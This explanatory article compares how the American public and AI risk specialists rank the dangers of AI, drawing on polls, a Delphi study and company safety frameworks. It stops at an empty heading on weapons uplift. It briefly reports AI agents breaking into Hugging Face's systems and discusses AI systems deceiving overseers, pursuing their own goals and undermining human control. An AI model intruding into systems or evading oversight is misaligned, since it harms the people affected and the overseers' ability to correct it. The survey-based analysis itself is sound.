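# How the Public and Experts Rank the Dangers of AI Behavior

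## What is being ranked, and who counts as an expert?

Research on the perceived dangers of AI compares how different groups rate the harms that AI systems might cause. Pollsters question the lay public, meaning people with no professional expertise in AI, usually through a population survey. Universities and institutes question AI experts, a label that covers anyone a study recruits as knowledgeable about AI. The ratings matter because companies and governments cannot give every danger equal attention when they write rules about what a chatbot must refuse and what a developer must test before release.

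People often say that the public and AI experts fear different things. In this account, the public worries about offensive speech, misinformation and lost jobs. Safety researchers, the small share of AI experts who work to prevent serious harm from AI, worry about systems that help someone build a weapon, act on their own, or deceive the people in charge of them. Whether this account is right depends a good deal on how the question was worded and who answered it.

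### Four meanings of "dangerous"

Someone who calls a thing dangerous may mean that it worries them, that it will probably happen, that it would be terrible if it did, or that somebody ought to deal with it before other problems. Survey researchers ask about these separately, as worry, likelihood, severity and priority for action. Likelihood is how probable a person judges a harm to be within a stated period, and severity is how bad they judge it would be if it happened.

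Ranking the same dangers by different criteria can easily produce different orders. Suppose it is nearly certain that a chatbot will insult some user this year, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a terrorist will use a chatbot's help to release a pathogen that kills a million people. The insult ranks first by likelihood, and the pathogen ranks first by severity. Multiplying the pathogen's probability by its death toll gives an expected loss of a thousand lives, so someone who prioritizes by expected harm would start with the pathogen. Another person might accept these numbers and still start elsewhere, because they think nobody can do much about pathogens or that the job is for the police.

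Real respondents do this too. Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks two at a time, on several questions. Nuclear war came 7th for worry, 98th for deaths caused in the past year, 5th for the harm it could do in a disastrous year and 21st for government spending. Smoking came 1st for deaths and 68th for worry. (Deaths in the past year are only a rough stand-in for likelihood, but the spread is wide enough that this hardly matters.)

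People use the word "risk" for different combinations of the four. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, adapt a definition from the US standards agency NIST in which risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Ordinary respondents may understand the word differently. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, reported that people rated the "risk" of catching a cold at least as high as the risk of getting AIDS. Their risk ratings mostly followed probability, while their demand for action followed severity. *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, a published reply, attributes this to quirks of his research designs and argues that both probability and severity drive the demand for action.

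*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. For each risk, panelists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The study ranks risks by the resulting average, which it calls severity. This average combines how likely each level of harm is with how bad it would be, so very different risks can get the same score. A risk with an 80% chance of minor harm (2) and a 20% chance of catastrophe scores 2.6, as does one with a 40% chance of minor harm, a 60% chance of substantial harm (3) and no chance of catastrophe. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by average severity but 8th when panelists were asked to name their top three concerns. Part of that difference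 may come from who answered, since panelists rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

The order of the questions can also change the answers. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, gave 1,352 people the same questions in different orders. People's answers to a general question about risk were closer to their specific ratings when the general question came after the specific ones. Their ratings of severity and feeling moved towards their ratings of probability when the probability questions came first. Two polls with identical wording may therefore not be quite comparable if they ask the questions in a different order.

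### Behaviors and effects

Offensive speech, weapons uplift, deception and autonomous action are behaviors, or things an AI system does. Weapons uplift is help that makes someone more able to build or use a weapon, including cyberweapons. Deception is causing false beliefs in the people who use or oversee the system, in a way that serves some goal. Autonomous action is taking many steps in the world without a person approving each one. Job loss and loneliness are effects that happen to people after they or their employers start using AI systems. A translation system can put a translator out of work even if it behaves flawlessly, and the better it behaves, the more likely that is.

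Many surveys list behaviors alongside the effects they can cause, which makes the resulting ranking hard to interpret. One respondent may pick "deception" and another "fraud" with the same scenario in mind, yet their answers will count as disagreement. Behaviors and effects also need different remedies. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but no rule about what a model may say will determine what happens to employment. If the public ranks job loss first, a labor ministry can use that result, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which model behavior to fix.

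Li and colleagues distinguish a failure in how a system is built, released or used from the harm that may follow. They showed 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures not visible there, such as problems with how developers collect data, and people cannot rank failures they have not noticed.

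How a list divides up the dangers can also affect their ranking. Saeri and colleagues used 24 categories, among them "inequality & unemployment" (an effect), "competitive dynamics" (a condition of the industry) and "false information", which includes errors a system spreads inadvertently and so is not deception in the sense used here. Weapons fall under two categories. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as weapons design and deception that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system pursuing its own goals. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, as the study acknowledges. When each panelist may choose only three concerns, splitting a danger in two can lower the score of each half. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the same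 difficulty on a smaller scale. It lists "malicious use" (11%) and "misuse" (10%) separately, and includes jobs (7%), an effect, on the same list.

### Level and order

Two groups can also disagree in two ways. In the invented ratings below, a group of experts and the public in each of two countries, A and B, rate four behaviors from 1 (no danger) to 10 (extreme danger).

| Danger | Experts | Public of A | Public of B |
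|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Deception | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Autonomous action | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Offensive speech | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The public in A rates each of the four dangers two points higher than the experts do but ranks them in the same order, so the two groups differ in level. In B, the difference is in order, because the public's average rating matches the experts' but its ranking is the reverse of theirs.

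The averages alone would show a gap in A and perfect agreement in B. The correlation alone, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, would show perfect agreement in A (+1) and complete opposition in B (−1). In A, people can argue about how strict the rules should be overall, but they agree on which rule to write first. In B, they disagree only about which rule to write first.

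Level is harder to interpret than order, since some people simply give higher numbers than others. Methods that make people choose between risks avoid this problem by measuring only order. For example, in Friedman's paired comparisons, each risk's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so the average across all risks is always one half, however dangerous people think they are. The scores therefore can't show whether one group is more alarmed than another.

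Actual data usually contain some of each. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, good and bad. The experts rated the developments as more likely on average, but the two groups' likelihood ratings correlated at 0.73.

### Three groups called experts

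Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data. Survey organizers tend to find them through the author lists of technical conferences. These researchers know how the systems work, but most of them do not study harm for a living.

Specialists in AI risk and governance study harm, though often not from the technical side. Saeri and colleagues required panelists to have either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at a research lab, government agency or think tank, or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions risk practitioners from financial services alongside staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. The panel therefore includes some safety researchers, but its average is not the average for safety researchers alone.

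Safety researchers work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or looking for ways to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. There are few of them, and they seldom make up much of an expert sample.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. There were about ten safety researchers at most, and most came from a single fellowship program, so their exact average deserves little weight. But with a gap this large, a survey of "AI experts" could find either view, depending on whom the organizers invited.

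By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a standing panel of forecasters, reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But those forecasts concern AI progress, and people who agree on how fast AI will advance may still disagree about what to fear from it.

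How experts are recruited can matter as much as their profession. Brauner and colleagues required their experts to have more than a year's experience in AI and at least basic knowledge of it, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Saeri and colleagues accepted volunteers through a public form, and they concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled attendees of an invitation-only gathering. One reader objected in a comment that the organizers had chosen guests partly for sharing a cluster of beliefs, then given them memos reflecting the core of those beliefs before asking for their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of self-selection. Before the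 event began, people who had chosen to attend it at Harvard put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023.

For these reasons, results from one group of experts may not hold for another. The public could rank weapons uplift lower than a panel of governance specialists does without ranking it lower than machine-learning researchers do.

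### Three explanations for a gap

When a survey asks the public and experts the same question and their answers still differ, the first explanation people give is that the public misjudges how likely the harms are. If so, the two groups should disagree when asked how probable each harm is, and the disagreement should shrink when members of the public receive good information. Members of the public who are already better informed should also be closer to the experts. A shrinking gap doesn't prove this explanation, though, because people may move towards an expert's figure out of deference, without learning anything about the danger.

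Or the groups may hold different values. Two people can agree that an AI system has a 1% chance of helping to cause a mass poisoning this decade, agree on how many would die, and still disagree about whether to deal with that before the daily harassment of teenagers. One may care most about the worst outcome, the other about harm to people who never chose the risk. If values explain the gap, it should remain even when the groups agree on the facts. The groups should also differ mainly in which risks they prioritize, while giving similar answers about likelihood and severity. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction between disagreements among their own panelists. They describe disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible for a risk as largely normative.

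The remaining possibility is that the experts are wrong. A blind spot is a danger that experts underrate because of their training, position or methods. If blind spots explain the gap, expert ratings should vary with the experts' own backgrounds, and over time events should match the lay ranking better than the experts' ranking. Both signs are hard to interpret. In Field's survey, the participants least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which looks like a blind spot among machine-learning researchers. It is equally possible that people who were already worried chose to read about safety. Sjöberg suggested that experts in general may form a view of a risk first and choose their field partly because of it. Events are hard to interpret because a single disaster does not refute an expert who gave it a 5% chance. Testing such estimates requires a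 record of many predictions, and for the gravest dangers, nobody wants to collect one because that could mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

These explanations can all be true at once. The public might overestimate one harm by mistake, rank another higher because of what it values, and be right about a third that the experts have missed. A poll about worry alone cannot distinguish these cases, because any of them could produce a high level of worry. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same people separately about likelihood, severity and priority, and then see where the answers differ.

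## What do members of the public say they fear most from AI?

Misinformation, loss of human control and job losses each rank at or near the top in some polls of Americans about the dangers of AI. Which comes first depends a good deal on which other dangers are listed and whether pollsters ask about worry, risk or what the government should do. These polls rarely include offensive speech, and it isn't among the main themes when people answer in their own words.

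### Where job loss ranks

Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, the polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel how concerned they were about 15 possible effects of AI. Each person rated a random ten of the 15.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% | 12% |
| Less human oversight in decisions | 57% | 80% | 10% |
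| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% | 15% |
| Erosion of privacy | 54% | 81% | 11% |
| Manipulation of behavior | 53% | 80% | 11% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% | 14% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 50% | 78% | 9% |
| Dependency on technology | 49% | 77% | 11% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 47% | 78% | 9% |
| Power of technology companies | 46% | 74% | 16% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% | 8% |
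| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% | 13% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% | 14% |
| Help with crime | 39% | 69% | 18% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% | 19% |

Deepfakes, which are convincing fake video or audio, ranked first, 18 points above jobs, which ranked 11th. About 730 people rated each item, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly five points. The order of many neighboring items could easily be different, but the gap between deepfakes and jobs is too large to be due to chance.

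The exact rank of jobs also depends on how one counts. Jobs rise to 8th if people who are "somewhat concerned" are included, and fall to about 13th if people who were not sure are left out. Including the "somewhat concerned" also moves political propaganda from third to joint tenth, because relatively few people are mildly worried about it.

The research firm Public First also found that misinformation was the AI risk that worried Americans most at the time, although they said they were most familiar with the risk of AI causing unemployment.

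People rank job loss low among their fears even though most expect it to happen. In YouGov's survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the total number of US jobs, and only 7% expected it to increase them. Fewer felt threatened themselves. Among employed respondents, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI. Many people seem to expect the losses to fall on someone else, which may be why they don't rank job loss higher.

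Jobs placed higher in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each of five consequences:

- AI hacking secure computer systems, 73%
- the elimination of many jobs, 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%
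- greater economic inequality, 54%
- human extinction, 33%

These five don't include deepfakes, propaganda or privacy, all of which ranked above jobs in YouGov's survey, so jobs could come second here and still rank much lower on a longer list. The wording also matters, because people's ratings of "risk" in Sjöberg's studies mostly followed probability, and most Americans think job losses are probable.

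Protecting workers roughly ties for first among the public's priorities for government action on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research center NORC ran from September 24 to 28, using a panel designed to represent the US population. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. The question measured priorities for action rather than worry, and it covered hopes as well as dangers.

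Democrats and Republicans differ more on the middle of the AP-NORC list than on the top. Most Democrats and Republicans agree on human control and workers, but Democrats care more about the environment, and Republicans more about the economy and competition with China. The ABC News poll has a similar pattern. Far more Democrats (66%) than Republicans (36%) saw a high risk of greater inequality, but in both parties it ranked below losing the ability to make decisions and above extinction.

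Otherwise, the parties differ mainly in how worried they are about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18 to 21 poll for the Economist in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

Chapman University in California runs a recurring survey of what Americans fear, and most of its items are unrelated to AI. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes the results that the university collected in the spring and published in October. AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. AI harming the environment came just after high medical bills, which were 18th. AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25, but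 behind climate change. Respondents were more afraid of what AI might do to the economy as a whole than of AI replacing workers, even though replacing workers could be a large part of the economic harm.

### What people bring up themselves

A closed list can make people rate dangers they had never thought about, and it leaves out any danger that the pollster didn't think of. Open questions avoid both problems, although somebody still has to sort the answers into categories.

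Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave, in their own words, were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can exploit it, and that it is not controlled and regulated enough. Job loss was not among them, but that may be because people were asked about safety, and a translator who expects to lose her income to AI may be angry without calling it unsafe.

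In the second half of April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,184 American panel members, starting with a broader question. The interviewer asked what they would want to say if they could speak to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Each conversation had at most 12 questions. Software then helped sort the answers into 13 themes.

Among the participants, 63% talked about everyday uses of AI, mostly with approval. "Information integrity and bias" was the second most-mentioned theme, and people were fairly negative about it. Participants also brought up the trustworthiness of AI companies (32%), work and the economy (29%), privacy (21%), long-term existential risk (20%) and the environment (12%).

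The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, and YouGov warns that they do not represent the nation. People who dislike AI too much to talk to one are presumably missing. The shares count everyone who discussed a topic, including those who were hopeful about it, so 29% is not the share who fear for jobs. Asking people to address company bosses probably encourages complaints about products and the bosses themselves.

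Ordinary polls also show distrust of AI companies. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of adults thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, while 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier. The same share that expected worker replacement, 78%, thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Some people's fear of losing work may therefore be hard to separate from resentment of those who stand to gain.

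YouGov's interviews also suggest that the order of concerns can differ between countries. Creativity and intellectual property was the least-mentioned theme in the United States, while in Britain a similar topic was the most engaging and drew the most negative comments.

Still, the open answers agree with YouGov's closed list in placing the reliability of information near the top, ahead of jobs. "Misinformation" covers several things, including errors, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, and fraud, such as someone using AI to fake a politician's voice. A respondent who says she can no longer believe what she sees may have either in mind.

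Members of the public also fear that AI will weaken human abilities and relationships, a concern the popular account leaves out. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expect AI to erode than to improve people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. In YouGov's list, concerns about creativity, dependency and face-to-face contact all ranked slightly above concerns about jobs. In the ABC News poll, the share who saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves was within three points of the share for jobs. Among people under 50, 67% saw a high risk of this loss, a larger share than among adults overall.

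### Offensive speech and other bad output

This evidence offers little support for the claim that the public ranks offensive speech near the top. None of YouGov's 15 items concerns insults, slurs or hateful output. The closest is the reinforcement of societal biases, which came last. But that item is a poor measure of concern about offensive speech, because a hiring system can reject every applicant over 50 without using offensive language.

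A poll that never mentions offensive chatbots can't show that people are indifferent to them. Open answers are better evidence, since anyone troubled by offensive chatbots could have said so. Offensive speech is not among the main reasons that Civiqs reports, and none of YouGov's 13 themes is about it. YouGov may have counted some complaints about offensive output under misuse, a theme that covers self-harm, violence and crime, or under "information integrity and bias". But if such complaints had been common, they would probably have had their own theme, as art and copyright did.

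In YouGov's survey, 67% said that the company behind an AI system should be legally responsible, alone or together with the user, if someone uses the system to create defamatory content, and 74% said the same about content that encourages self-harm. These answers are about blame, and a person can want a company to be liable for something they rarely worry about.

Inaccuracy is a more common complaint. In a nationally representative survey that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% were concerned that information produced by AI might be inaccurate. Americans, however, trust AI more to be accurate than to be unbiased or ethical. In YouGov's survey, 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, compared with 56% for making unbiased decisions and 64% for making ethical ones. One possible explanation is that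 people often ask chatbots for facts but seldom let them make ethical decisions, so factual errors bother them more even though they expect AI to do worse on ethics.

A few of YouGov's interviewees described how they would like a chatbot to behave. One woman over 55 wanted companies to protect children who use their systems and to stop those systems from giving deceptive or inaccurate answers. A man between 35 and 44 wanted to set how autonomous the AI is, so that he could choose when it makes suggestions and when it acts. Two people are too few to show how common these wishes are, but they raised deception and autonomous action, which are popularly seen as safety researchers' concerns.

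### Misuse and human survival

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on September 30, found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

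Recent news probably contributed. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and by September several AI companies were calling for slower development. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% had followed the news about those calls.

Other questions about survival produce much lower figures. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% were at least somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, and only 18% were very concerned. In October, 33% told ABC News and its partners that there was a high risk of extinction. The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% considered extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

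Alarm may have grown between April and September, but the polls' questions are too different to measure the change. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, a weaker claim than YouGov's, that it "will cause" the end of the human race. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer.

People in YouGov's survey were less worried about human extinction than about jobs or misinformation. The share who were very concerned about the end of the human race was less than half the share for jobs, less than a third of the share for deepfakes, and the lowest of the 15 items on the list. In the ABC News poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov measured concern and ABC News measured perceived risk. Extinction would surely have come first if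 either had asked which outcome would be worst.

In Jain's poll, voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading political issue. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with one in 17 of all voters.

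Jain's headline attributes this to not caring. Some respondents may instead have used "likely" loosely or been thinking of a distant century. Others may feel there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders quote, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He named job losses, including his own, as his first concern, and also brought up the film *Terminator*.

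A minority of people worry a great deal about AI threatening humanity's survival. Only one in five people in YouGov's interviews brought up existential risk, but they mentioned it nearly six times each on average, in conversations of at most 12 questions. Comments on this theme were more negative than those on any other.

Less drastic worries about control rank much higher. A decline of human oversight in decision-making came second on YouGov's list, and keeping AI under human control was one of the two leading priorities in the AP-NORC survey. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of a bank's software turning down a loan, others of a system that nobody can switch off. Either way, the results suggest that the public, as well as specialists, worries about AI acting without human approval. YouGov also asked about deadly force, and 53% trusted US military leaders more than the military's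 AI systems to decide on its use, while 3% trusted the AI more.

When they have to choose, people worry more about misuse than about AI acting independently. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. It is less clear what kind of misuse they had in mind. Deepfakes and propaganda, which are also mostly misuse, were both in the top three in YouGov's table, while harmful weapons came 12th and crime 14th. Even so, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about weapons, though that item is broader than weapons uplift because it could include arms that a government builds for itself.

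Concern about hacking may have risen since then. It led the ABC News list in October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, though "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean a criminal using a chatbot or an agent acting on its own. Even before the break-in, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

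### Changes since 2025

More Americans now expect AI to reduce jobs. The share who thought it would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise in the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%.

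These figures track one expectation at a time. They show that people consider job losses more likely than they did in 2025, but not whether the fear of job losses has grown faster than the fear of misinformation. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Chapman's survey is more useful because it ranks AI against Americans' other fears. In 2026, fears about AI were among its top ten for the first time.

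The alarming news of the summer seems to have had less effect on how people judge AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. Reuters reports that the share who see a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March, but the increase is within the poll's margin of error. It is harder to say whether the summer changed the order of people's fears. The simplest way to find out would be to ask a similar sample about YouGov's 15 items again.

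## Which AI behaviors do safety researchers rank as most dangerous, and why?

Specialists in AI risk rank weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous capabilities at or near the top. Safety researchers also pay much attention to AI systems that mislead the people in charge of them or act against their wishes. But the specialists also rank false information in their top five, so their views are closer to the public's than the popular account suggests.

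The fullest recent ranking is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which surveyed 272 panelists from 37 countries. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Safety researchers were only part of this panel, so their priorities are easier to see in the safeguards AI companies have adopted and the experiments the researchers choose to run.

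### The Delphi ranking

Panelists rated the risks in September 2025 and could explain their ratings. They could then revise their answers in October and again in November. Of the 272 panelists, 214 finished all three rounds. Each person rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people qualified to rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 qualified to rate environmental harm.

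MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, has published the wording of the severity question. Panelists answered it once for "business as usual", in which organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The study defines each of its five levels of severity in ten areas of harm, including these three:

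| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor profanity or slurs |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech, or false stories that reach thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
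| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalization, nationwide disinformation |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Civil wars, people unable to tell what is true |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, panelists were supposed to use the highest level that applied. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Treating a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths is a value judgment.

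These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
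| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The first and fifth scores differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within the five means little. Panelists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more. They thought false information was quite likely to do serious harm, but less likely than the other four to cause a catastrophe. When catastrophic outcomes are left out of the average, false information scores highest of the five, at about 3.2, and dangerous capabilities score lowest, at about 3.1.

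The study has a separate category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, which is close to what safety researchers call loss of control. This category was not in the top five by average severity, but the panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the chance for false information. A ranking by chance of catastrophe would therefore be closer to the popular picture of what safety researchers fear.

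Unlike the other risks, competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to release systems before their rivals do, is not an AI behavior. Peter Slattery, one of the study's organizers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

The percentages deserve caution. Panelists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding these figures, since the categories overlap and a single disaster could fall under several. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes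 higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do.

In a comment on the post announcing the study (Slattery, 2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the figures would change if the question covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they would hardly change, panelists may have been blaming AI for dangers that exist anyway.

Different people rated different risks, so the ranking could partly reflect how pessimistic each group is. If weapons specialists are more pessimistic by temperament than, say, discrimination specialists, that alone will push weapons up the ranking. If everyone exaggerated every risk equally, all the scores would rise but the order would stay the same.

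### Toxic content, false information and jobs

The category closest to offensive speech is "exposure to toxic content", which covers much more than insults, including hate speech, pornography, child sexual abuse material and advice that encourages violence. It is not among the five most severe risks or the five that panelists most often named as a top concern. A chatbot that was only rude would do negligible harm on the study's scale.

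Some panelists took toxic content more seriously than that. One wrote that it had already led to deaths and could do lasting damage to children. Another thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because a catastrophe would also require something like a widespread collapse of institutions. Panelists also disagreed about who was to blame. One argued that most toxic output comes from users who push the system to produce it, while another blamed developers, who choose the training data and filters.

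False information ranks much higher, even though that category mainly covers inadvertent errors. Deliberate campaigns fall under a separate category, "disinformation & influence". Another category, "loss of consensus reality", covers personalized falsehoods that leave people without a shared set of facts. When panelists chose up to three risks that concerned them most, the top choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%.

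Two of the five are about people being misled. In YouGov's spring survey, the American public ranked deepfakes first and political propaganda third, so misinformation is unlikely to be what the public and safety researchers disagree about.

Under pragmatic mitigations, panelists still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm, at 12% each, and power centralization and "inequality & unemployment", at 11% each. "Inequality & unemployment", which covers job losses and worse jobs, missed the top five for severity. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell to 9%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

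The panel apparently thought that reasonable efforts would greatly reduce the danger from weapons, whose chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points, but would still leave a considerable economic danger. One panelist said this was because inequality is deeply rooted in economic and social systems. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on a model cannot fix such problems, which need competition policy and labor protections. Some panelists may also have been thinking more about money than deaths, since a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

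### What triggers a company's safeguards

Several AI companies have published frameworks listing the abilities that would lead them to add safeguards to a model or delay its release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and adds harmful manipulation and systems that might undermine human control.

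Anthropic's regular risk report for August 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a system given important work acts against its developer's intentions.

All three companies prioritize weapons uplift and some form of autonomous action. They are concerned about deception mostly because a system could use it to get around human control. None of these documents sets a threshold for insults, ordinary factual errors or job losses.

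The companies' safety staff may still consider those harms serious. Among other conditions, OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be either sudden or beyond repair. Gradual job losses could cost more than that and still fall outside the framework. The companies are also listing dangers they can do something about, and they mostly can't do anything about job losses.

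Of the abilities the companies have tracked, persuasion is the closest to the public's worries about misinformation, but they have disagreed about whether to track it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and left its other rules to cover it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the categories it tracks.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a wider scope. Its 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but does not rank them. Malicious use includes criminal use of fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The report covers nearly everything near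 the top of the public's lists, so experts who survey the whole field do not overlook those dangers.

### Weapons uplift

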